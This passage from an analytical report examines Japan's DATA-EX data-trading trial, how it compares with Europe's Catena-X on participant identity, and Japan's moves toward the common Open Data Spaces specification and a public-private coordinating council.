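| All fourteen listings | 795 | 222 | 56 | 166 | 101 |

The 56 units sold were 7% of those issued, the figure the DSA gives, but about 25% of those offered for sale. Most of the shortfall arose because sellers never put 573 units on the market. Seven of the fourteen listings had no units for sale, yet five of those seven attracted bids for a total of 40 units, including 16 units of the lorry data.

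Even when a type of data had both buyers and sellers, their prices could be far apart. For the smart-building data, sellers asked ¥450,000 in total for 40 units, an average of ¥11,250, while buyers bid ¥20,000 for ten, an average of ¥2,000. One unit sold for ¥10,000. If both totals include that sale, the nine unfilled bids averaged about ¥1,100, about a tenth of the remaining sellers' average asking price.

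For the data on small firms, by contrast, the same calculation gives an average asking price of about ¥330 for the unsold units and an average of about ¥210 for the unfilled bids. People might well have closed a gap of that size by revising their orders, but the system did not let anyone change a price or withdraw an order.

The DSA suspects that this restriction limited trading, and it probably did. A seller who can't correct a price has reason to offer only a few units, or none. But the restriction seems a weak explanation for the smart-building data, because the two sides valued it so differently that small price revisions would have made no difference.

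The participants' own explanations were that there were too few traders and that they had no realistic way to value dummy data or estimate what they would earn from using them. Brokers also found the work hard, because they had to understand what a dataset meant before they could judge it. They asked for objective review criteria and more detail on how granular the data were, the terms under which the provider had obtained them and how others had used them. The DSA says the listing process guarantees the quality and transparency of everything on the market, but the brokers' requests suggest that it can't do so yet.

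Even so, 80% of respondents judged the concept effective, with 70% choosing "fairly effective" and 10% "very effective". In a group of at most 24, that 10% is one or two people. The other 20% found it not very effective. This is compatible with the thin trading, since people can like the idea of a certificate backed by a third party without seeing anything they want to buy. One participant thought building enthusiasm for such a market mattered more than building the mechanism.

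These results do not show whether real demand exists. Bidders spent no real money, so a high bid is poor evidence that a company would pay. The tourism and disaster dataset brought in the most notional money, ¥90,000 for five units, but its buyers had placed orders to buy at whatever price the seller asked, which carried no financial risk. The lack of trade is equally poor evidence that demand is missing, because the buyers knew the data were useless to them and the rules stopped them from bargaining. A better test would use real data and real payments, let traders revise their orders, and check whether buyers bought again.

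## Connecting with Europe and with Japan's other data spaces

The DSA says that DATA-EX puts DFFT into practice because third-party trust services vouch for the participants and the data they exchange. Within Japan, the operator's identity checks and the signed logs can provide some of this assurance. But DFFT is about data that cross borders, so the claim also depends on whether a company in Germany, for example, has any reason to accept assurances issued in Japan.

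### Diplomatic promises and working systems

Koshizuka argued in *データ連携基盤の国内外動向* (2021) that a country's claims have no influence in international initiatives such as DFFT unless it has a working system. Bodies that write governance rules seldom adopt proposals that nobody has implemented, and Japan could hardly offer other countries a standard it didn't use itself. He thought there was still time, because no country yet had a well-designed system at national scale, although the German government had already budgeted €190 million (about ¥24 billion) for Gaia-X. By Koshizuka's test, DATA-EX gives Japan little influence so far, since there is no good evidence that it is in full operation.

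Diplomacy has moved faster. At Hiroshima in 2023, the G7 leaders endorsed the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, which is meant to put the principle of DFFT into practice and is now based at the OECD. Ishihara and Matsutsuka describe it as a way for governments to discuss shared problems through the existing committees of international organisations.

The EU and Japan made more specific commitments at their 2025 summit, which the International Data Spaces Association summarises in *EU–Japan Summit 2025* (2025). The EU's adequacy decision for Japan allows personal data to go there without extra safeguards, and the two sides agreed to extend it to universities, research and the public sector. They also agreed to pilot academic credentials that both sides can read. The association forecasts that technical alignment on access controls and provenance will follow.

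These commitments mostly concern what the law allows. A wider adequacy decision might let a German hospital send patient records to a Japanese university, but the hospital's software would still need a way to check that the request came from the university.

### DATA-EX and Catena-X compared

Ishihara and Matsutsuka examined this technical problem by comparing published documents for DATA-EX and Europe's Catena-X. They identified six kinds of object that an exchange creates and that someone must trust. For each, they asked how the data space makes it trustworthy at the start and how others can check it later.

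| Object | DATA-EX | Catena-X | Consequence for a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | account, which the operator's server checks | signed credential, which the data provider checks | needs a separate connector and account for each |
| Device (the connector's server) | own checks plus an outside certificate | own checks plus an outside certificate | the same certificate can serve both |
| Dataset | shared vocabularies; packages that the provider can sign | shared vocabularies, with over 100 ready-made models | small conversion, but terms differ |
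| Catalogue | modified DCAT version 2 | DCAT version 2 | small conversion |
| Contract | parties conclude it outside | connector can negotiate terms; parties conclude it outside | no obstacle |
| Transfer log | local, with an optional central service | local | no obstacle |

Participant identity is the hardest difference to reconcile. Each data space vets applicants by its own standards. Catena-X also uses the Gaia-X Digital Clearing House, an automated checking service that several data spaces can share. A company that passes receives a verifiable credential, a digital document that the operator signs. The company shows the credential to the data provider, which gets the operator's public key from a registry and checks the signature itself. In DATA-EX, the provider instead relies on the operator's server to confirm the company's account.

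Neither side can easily switch. According to Ishihara and Matsutsuka, Europe considers it essential that organisations control their own digital identities, which rules out accounts like DATA-EX's. Japan could adopt credentials, but the change could take a long time because the country has no law or guideline comparable to eIDAS 2.0, the EU's rules on digital identity wallets.

Ishihara and Matsutsuka's interim remedy is for a company to have a connector and an account for each data space. This might suit a parts manufacturer with customers in both Japan and Europe, but it gives up some of the original benefit of connectors, that an organisation would need only one. A company that trades in five incompatible data spaces would need five connectors and five accounts, and they acknowledge that even two of each are a large burden.

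In the longer run, Ishihara and Matsutsuka want mutual recognition, under which each side accepts the other's checks. Ideally governments would recognise each other's laws on digital trust, but countries have not fully managed this even for electronic signatures, which are already widely used. They therefore propose that private authentication frameworks recognise each other first and adapt as the law changes. Similarly, because a single international repository of terms would take years to agree, they suggest starting with an index matching terms in one data space to those in another.

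The study did not connect the two systems, and it did not address whether their connectors could communicate directly. Its finding on identity is still fairly strong, because it follows from the basic design of the two login systems. Its conclusion that datasets and catalogues need only small conversions is weaker, because format problems often appear only when somebody sends real data, as NEC found when it moved its city service from Toyama to Takamatsu.

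### A Japanese credential for European data spaces

Fujitsu then tried out part of this idea with NTT Docomo Business and Denso, and the three companies describe the trial in *令和７年度 ＧビズＩＤの民間サービス連携* (2026).

The trial addressed the difficulty Japanese companies had in joining European industrial data spaces. Companies normally join these with a European identifier, such as a VAT number. Cofinity-X, which operates a data space to Catena-X standards, accepted only such identifiers when it started in 2023, so Japanese companies could not join. A Japanese applicant later negotiated the use of its Japanese corporate number, but Cofinity-X needed several months to change its registration system.

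In the trial, a company logged in through GBizID, the Japanese government's login service for businesses. Fujitsu's software obtained the company's corporate number and issued a credential in the Gaia-X format. NTT Docomo Business checked the credential with a copy of the Gaia-X clearing house software, which it ran as a stand-in for a foreign trust service. Denso's application for battery passports (digital records of a battery's origin and make-up) then showed the other company's number and its official source.

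Such a check would help a battery recycler that asks a manufacturer for dismantling instructions. The two may have no contract, and the manufacturer wants to know that the recycler exists and has the right qualifications.

The system worked, but its developers were the only users, and they used it about ten times on a busy day. They also had to use GBizID's test environment, because the live service did not release corporate numbers to them. Even with access to the live service, the method would not cover sole traders and some partnerships, which have no corporate number.

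The companies concluded that private efforts alone were not enough. Countries may disagree about how a business should prove it exists, with one accepting the business's own declaration and another requiring an inspection of its premises. A Japanese credential could therefore pass every technical check and still not satisfy a European partner, so the companies want governments to negotiate common rules. This weakens the case for relying on private recognition instead of a public agreement, though private recognition can still help engineers prepare for one.

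### The DSA's foreign partners

The DSA has worked on international ties for most of its existence. In October 2021 it signed a cooperation agreement with a European group, the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA). IDSA (2021) announced that the two would work together on data quality, certification and architecture, consult each other on catalogues and data markets, and set up a hub for IDSA's work in Japan. The University of Tokyo now lists that hub among its activities.

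The DSA also leads the International Open Forum on Data Society, which brings together data-sharing bodies from Japan, Europe and the rest of Asia. According to the DSA (2023), the forum began as a Japanese proposal. The DSA also reported that the forum was working towards a common definition of a data space at a time when the standards bodies had none. By August 2025 the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a Japanese government agency, was using the forum's definition in its announcements.

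The DSA leads the IEEE working group on data trading systems (project P3800), a subject close to the DSA's own experiments with a data market. A standard for trading data would not by itself make a CADDE connector compatible with a European one, because the two would still identify participants differently.

In its 2021 survey for NEDO, PwC Consulting recommended that Japan give priority to Gaia-X, the International Data Spaces Association and HL7 FHIR, a standard for exchanging medical data. All three were global initiatives open to working with others. PwC saw Google, Amazon and Microsoft as competitors but thought some of their technology might still be useful.

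PwC also expected a link abroad to require connectors, conversions between data standards, and extra checks on CADDE's data providers and even on individual datasets. Ishihara and Matsutsuka found much the same obstacle with participants about four years later. The DSA's agreements have produced contacts and some shared vocabulary, but there is no good evidence that they have led to a working exchange between CADDE and a European data space.

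### The Ouranos Ecosystem

Japan's best-documented link with a European data space came through the Ouranos Ecosystem, the industrial data-sharing initiative that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) leads. Work began in 2022 at IPA's Digital Architecture Design Center. Ouranos started with one use, tracing batteries through the car industry's supply chain so that manufacturers could comply with European battery regulations, whereas CADDE's developers had started with a general connector and then looked for uses.

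That gave companies a reason to take part, because a battery maker that wants to sell in Europe has to collect the data anyway. In its July 2026 slides, *日本のデジタル・エコシステム 現在地とこれから*, IPA argues that firms can share the cost of meeting such rules and spend the savings on areas where they compete. The battery service opened in May 2024. The Automotive and Battery Traceability Center, an association created for this purpose, runs it.

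In April 2024, IPA and the association behind Catena-X agreed to test a connection. NTT DATA (2025), which developed the battery platform, ran the test from July 2024 to January 2025. The two systems differed in how they identified users, sent messages and structured data. NTT DATA put a layer between them to convert all three, and sent product carbon footprint data in both directions without changing either system.

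Such a layer is easier for companies exchanging data than running two connectors, because somebody builds the conversion once for everyone. However, the layer also converts the proof of identity, so each side has to trust its operator to vouch for companies on the other side. The test ran in a demonstration environment, and NTT DATA noted that regulatory and operational problems remained. The test is good evidence that a technical link is possible, but it linked Catena-X with Ouranos and did not involve DATA-EX.

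### Open Data Spaces

By early 2025 Japan had two government-backed approaches to the same general problem, each with its own specifications. On 15 October 2025, four organisations agreed to promote a common approach called Open Data Spaces. IPA's *Agreement to Jointly Promote the Dataspace Technical Concept As "Open Data Spaces"* (2025) lists them as IPA, the DSA, the University of Tokyo and the Robot Revolution & Industrial IoT Initiative, a private-led body for manufacturing technology.

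The specification has three main parts:

- The reference architecture model describes the parts of a data space and how they fit together.
- The protocols set out the messages that systems exchange and the order in which they do so.
- The middleware is open-source software that implements the protocols, so that developers need not write everything themselves.

The new specification is largely a renamed and more neutral version of the one for Ouranos, with the same abbreviations. IPA's design centre continued to lead the design, with Michitaka Tsuda as chief architect. The Open Data Spaces guidebook traces the core of the concept to sources outside Japan, namely American research papers of 2005 and 2006 on "dataspaces" and data mesh, an approach in which each department of an organisation manages its own data.

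The DSA committed to having its DATA-EX projects, in Japan and abroad, "reference" the architecture model and the protocols. The same commitment was made for METI's Ouranos projects and the robot initiative's data-sharing work. "Reference" could mean using the model as a design guide or installing software that follows every rule in the protocols. Only the second would ensure that a project's connector can exchange data with the others.

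When the DSA signed, IPA had not yet written the protocols in their new form. In December 2025, a prospective bidder for a publicity contract asked IPA to demonstrate the screens. In its published answers to bidders, IPA replied that only the concept and reference architecture were public, so it had no screens to show.

IPA released much more on 1 April 2026, including a second version of the architecture model, the protocols, the middleware, toolkits for developers, and guidebooks for users and developers (*Publication of Artifacts for Open Data Spaces (ODS)*, 2026). Each protocol has two layers, according to IPA's *Open Data Spaces Protocols (ODP)*. One defines the messages and rules without tying them to a technology, and the other gives an example of how to send the messages over ordinary web connections. Two companies could therefore build different software that follows the same procedure.

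Some companies have begun to try the approach. The internet company IIJ used NTT DATA's X-Curia software, which follows the reference model, to share equipment data and alerts between telecommunications and IT firms. クラウド Watch reported in September 2026 that IIJ and NTT Docomo Business had also completed a test by that July, connecting a data space that IIJ developed with NEDO funding to one that used Tractus-X, the open-source software behind Catena-X. According to Telecompaper, the companies confirmed that the two architectures could exchange data reliably.

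CADDE's future is much less clear. IPA's July 2026 slides still list DATA-EX among the activities that refer to or comply with the specification, but do not explain what has changed in its software. IPA's account of the April release does not mention CADDE, and IPA compiled the protocols from the results of NEDO's Ouranos project. There is no good evidence that anyone is adapting CADDE's connectors to the protocols, or that the DSA has decided to replace them.

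Gradual replacement seems more likely. CADDE 4.0 came out about three years before the protocols, so its users would need an update or a converter. New participants have little reason to start with CADDE because they can download IPA's middleware, which already follows the common specification. But this is a guess based on where the design work and funding are going. The DSA could still update the connector, or keep using CADDE's catalogue search and provenance functions alongside the new software.

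### The public-private council

On 20 June 2025, four months before the agreement, the government and business groups launched a council to coordinate work on data sharing. Its public members are the Digital Agency, METI, the communications ministry and IPA. Its private members are the business federation Keidanren, the DSA, the robot initiative and two digital policy and trust groups. The Digital Agency, IPA and Keidanren share the secretariat.

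The Digital Agency's March 2026 overview divides the work in two. METI and IPA, working mostly through Ouranos, lead on common specifications, international standards and finding uses for industrial data. The Digital Agency works out which Japanese trust services can support data exchange and what companies need to enter foreign data spaces. The Digital Agency's share includes the identity problem that Ishihara and Matsutsuka pointed out.

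The council's plan starts with a few hundred mostly large companies that must comply with environmental rules. Tentative targets then rise to 10,000 companies and eventually to a million. Trust services would also expand, first covering people and businesses, then linking with services abroad, and finally covering physical objects, data and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf). An AI agent requesting data for a company would presumably have to prove which company it represents and what that company allows it to do. The overview gives no technical design for this.

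The main argument for a common specification is that it saves money. The government's 2025 priority plan, which the Digital Agency quotes, aims to avoid duplicate investment in data sharing and to reduce the time and money needed to start. If each industry buys its own identity service and connector, the country pays several times for much the same software, and again to link the separate systems. IPA also warns in its slides that companies are unlikely to join of their own accord, so the plan relies heavily on government support at first and shifts more of the cost to industry later.

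Comments at a meeting of IPA's data committee on 5 August 2025 also pointed to problems with coordination. One was that the council's intended outcome was unclear and that the council urgently needed operating rules. Another was a request to clarify how the roles of the council, IPA, the DSA and the Digital Agency differed, because this would make it easier to recruit others. According to IPA's *第 4 回 データ環境推進委員会 議事要旨* (2025), the secretariat replied that it would consider putting the question to the council.

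The October agreement settled part of this question by confirming IPA as the lead on design. This left the DSA with a smaller role than the government had planned in 2021, especially in dealings with foreign systems. IPA now promotes the common specification abroad, and it made the agreement with Catena-X. The DSA still sits on the council, works on data markets, and leads the IEEE group and the international forum.
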